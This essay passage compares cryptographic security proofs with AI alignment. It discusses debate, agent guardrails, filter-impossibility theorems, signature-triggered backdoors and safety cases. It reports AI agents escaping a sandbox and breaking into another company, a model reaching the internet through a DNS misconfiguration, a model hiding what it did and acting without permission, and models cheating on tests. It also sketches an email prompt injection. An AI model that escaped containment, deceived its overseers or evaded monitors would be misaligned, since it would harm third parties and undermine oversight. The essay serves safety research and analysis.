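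Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves in some chess position. A written proof would need an answer to every defence, which is far too much to read. In a debate, one side plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. If White can force a win, a perfect player will do so against any opponent, so the judge learns the answer from a single game.

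In cryptographic terms, the rules of the debate are the system description, and success is defined as the judge reaching the right verdict. The theorem shows that a false answer can win only if the opponent makes a mistake, much as a reduction shows that a successful attack would solve a hard problem. It assumes that the judge evaluates single steps correctly and that both sides play perfectly, so it depends on the honest debater being capable enough. Security proofs for ciphers instead assume a limit on what the attacker can do.

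That assumption is often too strong, because perfect play can take an astronomical amount of computation. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a failure they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives an argument with, say, 100 steps for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but she can only guess when the judge asks where the mistake is, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find nothing wrong with the step she picks.

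In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a partial solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In its simplest form, one debater writes out a long computation step by step, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent that can use exponentially more. The method works for questions that people could settle by following explicit steps if they had enough time. It does not help when a model has learned something from its training data but cannot explain the reasons for it.

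The same three researchers addressed that gap in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim until it reaches one a person can judge. A prover gains little from an argument with one flaw hidden among 100 steps. The estimator can call each step 99% likely, which makes the whole argument only about 37% likely if the steps are independent. The prover cannot show which estimate is wrong because it does not know where the flaw is.

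An estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. If all 100 steps are certain and it calls each one 99% likely, the conclusion looks doubtful even though every estimate is almost right. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning roughly that the honest prover has an argument whose conclusion changes little under small errors in the probabilities. Nobody knows how many important true claims have such an argument.

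### What debate assumes about training

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with stated assumptions and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

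1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
4. The company's use of the agent can tolerate some errors.

The theorems support only part of the second claim. They describe the best strategies, but training may not find them, so one has to assume that it ends near an equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by arguing differently. Training also cannot reward arguments that the model never tries, and a model might avoid some deliberately to keep its behaviour from changing. The sketch requires guarantees that the model explores enough, but how to obtain them is an open research problem. If the judges make systematic mistakes, training will teach the debaters to exploit them.

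To support the third claim, the company keeps training the agent during use. The fourth claim is needed because training can limit how often an agent lies but cannot rule out a single lie. One false result in a thousand need not ruin a research project, but one irreversible action in a thousand may be too many. Researchers can test most of these claims in experiments, so confidence in them would be heuristic, much like confidence in a cipher.

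### Security games for AI agents

The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan reviews several attacks on AI safeguards in his slides *Cryptography and AI* and remarks that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to fill part of this gap with a game that defines security for AI agents.

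One proposal treats any AI system as two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model, and INFER turns a prompt and its context into a result. A predicate φ is true if the result is acceptable. φ can combine two tests, φ₁ for helpfulness and φ₂ for harmlessness, in which case it is false if either fails. The set ATK contains the attacker's powers, such as seeing the model, adding training data or changing the input the model uses to answer.

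Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email, and ATK allows the attacker only to change what the model reads. The user asks when her next meeting is, but the attacker has sent her an invitation containing hidden instructions to forward her messages. If INFER follows those instructions, φ₂ is false and the attacker has succeeded. If the assistant instead gives the paper's example of a useless answer, "the one which follows your current meeting", the answer is correct but φ₁ is false. In ordinary use, without an attacker, φ should hold, a requirement Villa and colleagues call completeness. As in cryptographic games, the attacker's advantage must be negligible.

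Current language models fall far short of this, as adaptive attacks on their defences have shown. The hardest part of applying the game is choosing φ. Villa and colleagues say no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system, so someone has to choose φ for each use. They prove that the modular approach is sound, so designers can deal with helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They also prove that current ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness, and recommend leaving private data out of training or restricting who sees the outputs.

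In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict only a language model's actions, without defining good answers. They treat the model as an attacker that knows all the rules, and put a monitor between it and everything it can affect. The monitor tracks the current state, computes the state each proposed action would produce, and blocks the action if that state breaks any rule on a fixed list.

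For example, suppose an agent may send at most $10,000 a day and tries to make three transfers of $4,000. A filter that examined each transfer separately would allow all three. The monitor allows the first two, which total $8,000, and blocks the third because it would raise the total to $12,000. A short induction proves that the system always obeys its rules, since the starting state obeys them and every permitted action leads to another state that does. The proof requires no hardness assumption and holds for any model, however capable.

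The guarantee requires that the model cannot bypass the monitor, change the rules or tamper with the solver that checks them, and that the recorded state matches the real one. Wu and colleagues state most of these conditions and exclude side channels. The guarantee also covers only what the rules cover, so the agent may still send $9,000 to a fraudster if no rule forbids it. Wu and colleagues report no successful attacks and no false alarms in a transfer test, where checks averaged 0.44 milliseconds. In their other main test, the monitor also blocked every unauthorised operation. Two scenarios provide little evidence of whether people can write good rules for an agent with broader powers. They also claim that a model trained to behave safely must have some reachable unsafe state, because its behaviour is undecidable. That does not follow, since a property can hold for a particular model even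 if no general method can decide it for all models.

### What filters cannot do

Many developers use filters, usually smaller programs that block harmful requests before the model sees them or harmful answers before the user does. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues used cryptographic assumptions to prove limits on this approach. Their co-author Shafi Goldwasser helped define secrecy as a guessing game in 1982.

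Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns prompt filters whose designers can send the model test prompts but cannot look inside it. The filter must let ordinary prompts through. They prove that for any varied source of ordinary prompts, there is some model with a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from the ordinary ones. The theorem covers filters that run significantly faster than the model. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that anyone can set quickly but that take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. The table lists this result and three related ones.

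| What the filter checks | Link between model and attacker | Assumption | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Prompts | They share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts | The attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
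| Answers | The model itself is malicious | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, even slower than the model |

According to these theorems, some models defeat every such filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This conclusion is stronger than what they proved, because a filter might work well for a particular model. They answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as when a thief used an apparently theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The attack on Fiat-Shamir proofs supports their argument. The risk depends on where the model came from. A company that trained its own model has some reason to think it is unlike the one in the theorem, while a customer of an unknown supplier has much less.

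The result on filtering answers depends on how hard it is to recognise harm. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily see that an answer is harmful. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers to cut costs.

Even when one safeguard is proven impossible, another may still work. A backdoor is a behaviour that only a secret input triggers, and researchers have shown how to hide one in some models so that testing cannot reveal it. Vaikuntanathan reports methods that remove such backdoors without detecting them, though only when the correct labels follow fairly simple mathematical patterns.

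Ball and colleagues use their theorems to question a proposal by Bengio and others to have a trustworthy AI system guard a more powerful one. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guard has to be as capable as the system it watches. This is a strong objection to a guard that must judge every answer unaided. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, however, the untrusted system must give the gatekeeper a proof with each answer, and checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. The proof gives the gatekeeper information that the filters in the theorems lack, but only for harms that somebody has managed to specify.

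## How far cryptography's experience applies to alignment

### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI safety have compared their problem with cryptography for more than a decade, and some already knew the critique of provable security. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe, published an essay that cites Koblitz and Menezes and lists several ways in which security proofs fail. One example is OMS, a signature scheme whose designers published a four-page security proof in 2007. Two years later other researchers easily broke the scheme, and its proof turned out to contain an error. MIRI concluded that nobody could build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, but still maintained that "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." It also thought friendliness, its word for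 having good goals, was much harder to define than security because the definition requires philosophy.

Cryptography's record does not show that security definitely requires proof. AES has no proof that covers all attacks, and it has lasted for 25 years. In 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, gave a better reason for wanting proofs, based on an AI that rewrites its own code many times. If each of 10,000 rewrites has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, all of them go right only about 37% of the time. If a machine checks a proof for each rewrite, the rewrites no longer fail independently, because every proof is sound as long as the underlying logic is. The specification can still be wrong, though, and then every rewrite preserves the same mistake.

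Yudkowsky later borrowed the "security mindset" from computer security. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which a security professional divides this mindset into two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining what adversaries might try and blocking it. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes a podcast in which Yudkowsky illustrates the harder part with a file of passwords. A careful programmer encrypts the file in case somebody steals it. A better programmer stores only a hash of each password combined with a random string, so that a thief who has the file still has to guess the passwords. The second design depends on fewer things staying secret. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, argues that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa, partly because an attacker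 will probably engineer any serious failure before it arises on its own.

Cryptographers have made the comparison too. Vaikuntanathan, whose slides draw on joint work with Shafi Goldwasser and others, thinks cryptography can offer AI its definitions, reductions and habit of asking what access the adversary has. He does not expect these to transfer unchanged. He describes cryptography as "theory first" and machine learning as "empirical", and says combining them needs new hard problems.

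In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) says the security mindset assumes that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be hard or valuable, and he sees no reason why they should. In his view, machine learning is unlike computer security, as most fields are, and nobody thinks parents need a security mindset to raise children. Pope also argues that a network trained to predict things does not try to make the world easier to predict, because it makes predictions without having prediction as a goal.

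### Agreeing on what counts as success

A cryptographer who claims to have broken a scheme can show that she wins a published security game. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to score well without being aligned.

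The lack of a definition counts against demanding proofs of alignment now, because a theorem would have nothing to prove. Attackers need a definition less. Bert den Boer could show that FEAL was broken without one, because he had recovered the key. Nor does anyone need one to see that an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers has failed. But without a definition, failed attacks are weak evidence of alignment, since a tester who finds nothing cannot say what she has ruled out. For now it is better to ask for more attacks than for proofs, as long as each tester states in advance which failure she is looking for.

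### Finding a hard problem to reduce to

Vaikuntanathan's slides show how much work a reduction takes even for one small part of an AI system. An embedding is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get nearby lists. Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, used an embedding to compare photos on a phone with a database. An attacker might alter a picture in the database until its numbers are no longer close to its entry, or frame someone by making an innocent picture whose numbers are close to an entry.

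In 2025 Vaikuntanathan and three colleagues proved that one way of shortening such lists resists both attacks, under an assumption. The method multiplies the list by a public table of random numbers. If the list may contain any numbers, the attack is easy. Suppose the table has one row, 1 and √2. The change (√2, −1) contributes √2 − √2 = 0, so an attacker can add it to any input without affecting the output. If only whole numbers from −3 to 3 are allowed, no nonzero change contributes exactly zero, and the closest is (3, −2), which contributes about 0.17. The theorem assumes that, for large tables, nobody can feasibly find a whole-number change that the table shrinks much more than the best known methods allow.

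The standard assumptions of cryptography, including those about lattices, were not enough for this proof, so the four researchers introduced a new one. Vaikuntanathan lists breaking it as an open problem. Because the assumption is new, it lacks the long record of failed attacks that makes a reduction to factoring valuable. The theorem also applies only after the trained network has turned a picture into a list of numbers. The proof relies on the network to give similar pictures nearby lists, and no proof shows that it does.

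A reduction for alignment would have to turn any misbehaving model into a solution to some long-studied problem, and no suitable problem is known. Debate comes closest to providing such a reduction, but its theorems depend on how capable the honest debater is. It would be reasonable to demand a reduction for parts of an AI system that perform a mathematical function, such as the signatures that protect a record of what agents did, but not for the whole system.

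### Widening the margin

A cipher's user can increase security by choosing a longer key, which takes very little extra computation. AI developers have no comparable setting. The closest is the system's capability, and lowering it makes the product worse.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as confidence in safety techniques grows. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that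 perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A more basic problem is that key length in cryptography measures the attacker's work, while perplexity measures the ability of a system that might become the attacker, and no formula converts one into the other. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the safety margin tends to shrink.

Developers can add layers of protection instead, much as a cipher designer adds rounds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or raise an alarm. How much the layers add depends on what an attacker can learn between them. Suppose an agent needs about 1,000 attempts to get past each of two layers. If it finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded, it needs about a million attempts. If it can tell when it has passed the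 first layer, it needs about 2,000, for the same reason that the forger of MQDSS signatures could add the attempts needed at each stage instead of multiplying them.

A cipher's designers can add a safety margin by lengthening the key, which takes little extra computation. Alignment has no equivalent, and this favours proofs, but more for the container around an AI model than for the model itself. Christine Peterson and her co-authors argue that the security of a formally secure system does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Their example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a computer-checked proof. Their claim is true of the attacks the proof covers, whereas an adjustable key length makes a cipher's security only approximately independent of the attacker's intelligence. A better attacker may still find a route, such as a side channel, that the formal description of the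 system omits.

### Attacking a design that keeps changing

Christiano once proposed that a "red team" look for situations in which a trained model would fail disastrously. Developers would add each failure to the training data and repeat until the team found no more. This is sensible, but retraining after each successful attack produces a new model, and the earlier failed attacks tested only the old one. FEAL's users had the same difficulty each time NTT changed the cipher, whereas cryptanalysts have studied the same AES since 2001.

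Evidence about one version of a model can be a poor guide to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the newer model was less honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Longer testing of GPT-6 Astra could not have revealed this. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* adds that builders of an ordinary internet service can use software that others have already checked, while builders of something new have to invent their own good practice.

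Outsiders also cannot see the designs of the laboratories' models. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but it asks its employees not to tell them about model architectures. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports this arrangement and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they had warned internally about new architectures that could make models harder to understand. Laboratories have commercial and security reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents their designs from getting the scrutiny that a published cipher gets.

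The best argument for wanting theorems about training methods is that they would still apply when the model changes, just as the proof for counter mode holds for any good block cipher. Nobody has such a theorem, so for now developers have to attack each version quickly and keep it unchanged while they do. Automated attackers may shorten the time needed, as the 60-hour attack on HAWK suggests. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its own training environment.

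### When the system may be the adversary

Unlike a cipher, an AI system may help to defeat its own safeguards. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pope wrote in 2023, when there was little evidence that trained systems search for gaps in the rules around them, and the part of his argument that relied on this has held up badly. His broader view, that good training can produce good behaviour, does not depend on that part.

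In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He now leads a research centre working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case today's methods fail completely.

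A model penalised in training for failing a test may learn to recognise the test, so passing it again does not show that the model behaves well elsewhere. Vaikuntanathan describes an extreme case, in which a malicious developer builds a signature check into a network. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the network gives whatever output the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Finding such an input without the private key would mean forging a signature, so the backdoor is as hard to find by testing as the signature is to forge. A tester might still find it by inspecting the network's internals, and it is an open question whether a developer can hide a backdoor in a classifier from someone who does that.

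More testing from outside is therefore the weakest response to this difference. Proofs that hold for every possible model are worth more in alignment than in cryptography because they do not depend on the model's cooperation. The monitor that enforces a daily limit on an agent's transfers has such a proof. For behavior the monitor's rules do not cover, testers need access to the model's internals and training history. They should also account for the possibility that a model used as a red team could fail on purpose.

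### Noticing a failure in time

An eavesdropper who breaks a cipher has good reason to keep it secret, and messages he has already recorded stay readable after users switch to a new cipher. Some AI failures are easier to catch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed recorded activity from July through a new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. But OpenAI built the system after that incident, so the replay resembles testing a defence against a known attack. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes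 later.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report in Chinese. It has also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. No cryptographer could withdraw a broken cipher from use that fast, and where an error can be seen and undone, developers can learn from attacks and incidents without a proof. But a single action can do permanent harm before the model is stopped, and a monitor does nothing about failures it does not recognise. In these cases, neither more testing nor a faster way to stop the model is enough, and a developer without a proof should keep the dangerous action out of the system's reach.

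### Safety cases

A safety case, like the one sketched for debate, lies between a proof and a list of test results. It may include theorems, but it can also rest on experiments and expert judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Koblitz and Menezes wanted people to describe a security proof as an argument whose conditions everybody can see, and a safety case is close to that.

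On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" because it doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model. By November OpenAI said it was using safety cases.

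Engineers usually start a safety case by drawing a boundary around the parts they are responsible for and stating the conditions in which the system will operate. Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they then usually consider harm from intended use, not from adversaries. A cryptographer would insist on defining security against an adversary. For a training run, the definition might treat the model itself as the attacker, at any stage of the run, in as many copies as the run uses, with all its tools and full knowledge of the safeguards. The attack would succeed if any copy reached the live internet or communicated with agents from which OpenAI meant to isolate it. This definition doesn't cover whether the model has good goals, but two people would agree on whether an attack had succeeded.

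The case would then list its assumptions. One is that the network has no open route to the internet, which was false in September. Another is that the monitors can follow what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI tries to keep this true by hiding the reasoning from automated graders, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to write it whatever it was doing. This assumption is falsifiable in Naor's sense, because one transcript of misbehaviour that a monitor missed would refute it for that monitor. The assumptions also need to be quantified. OpenAI asks for monitors with high recall, which catch most misaligned actions. A monitor that catches 99% of them still misses about ten in every thousand, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one missed action can do.

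OpenAI's procedure treats a failed assumption much as HAWK's designers treated theirs. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese business-news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a newly found flaw that could invalidate the case must trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The guidelines provide for independent attack by requiring another member of the team to write a dissent that looks for holes in the case, which the people training the model have to answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. These checks are useful, but everyone involved works for the company that wants the run to continue. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four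 months and test four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that the monitors would detect reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

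Compared with the AES competition, this is a beginning. An independent attack on a training run would need attackers the developer did not choose, a fixed version of the model and its safeguards, time to design adaptive attacks, and freedom to publish the results. The attackers could also test weakened versions with one layer of safeguards switched off, as cryptanalysts attack ciphers with fewer rounds. If agents escape easily once a single layer is gone, the safety margin is one layer, and users can track how it shrinks as models improve.

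Mowshowitz doubts that carrying out everything on OpenAI's list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about safety cases that enumerate risks. A list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and reductions were attractive mainly because they avoided that limit. A safety case can partly avoid it by claiming an outcome. The claim "No agent reaches the internet" covered the DNS misconfiguration before anyone knew about it, while a list of blocked routes would not have.
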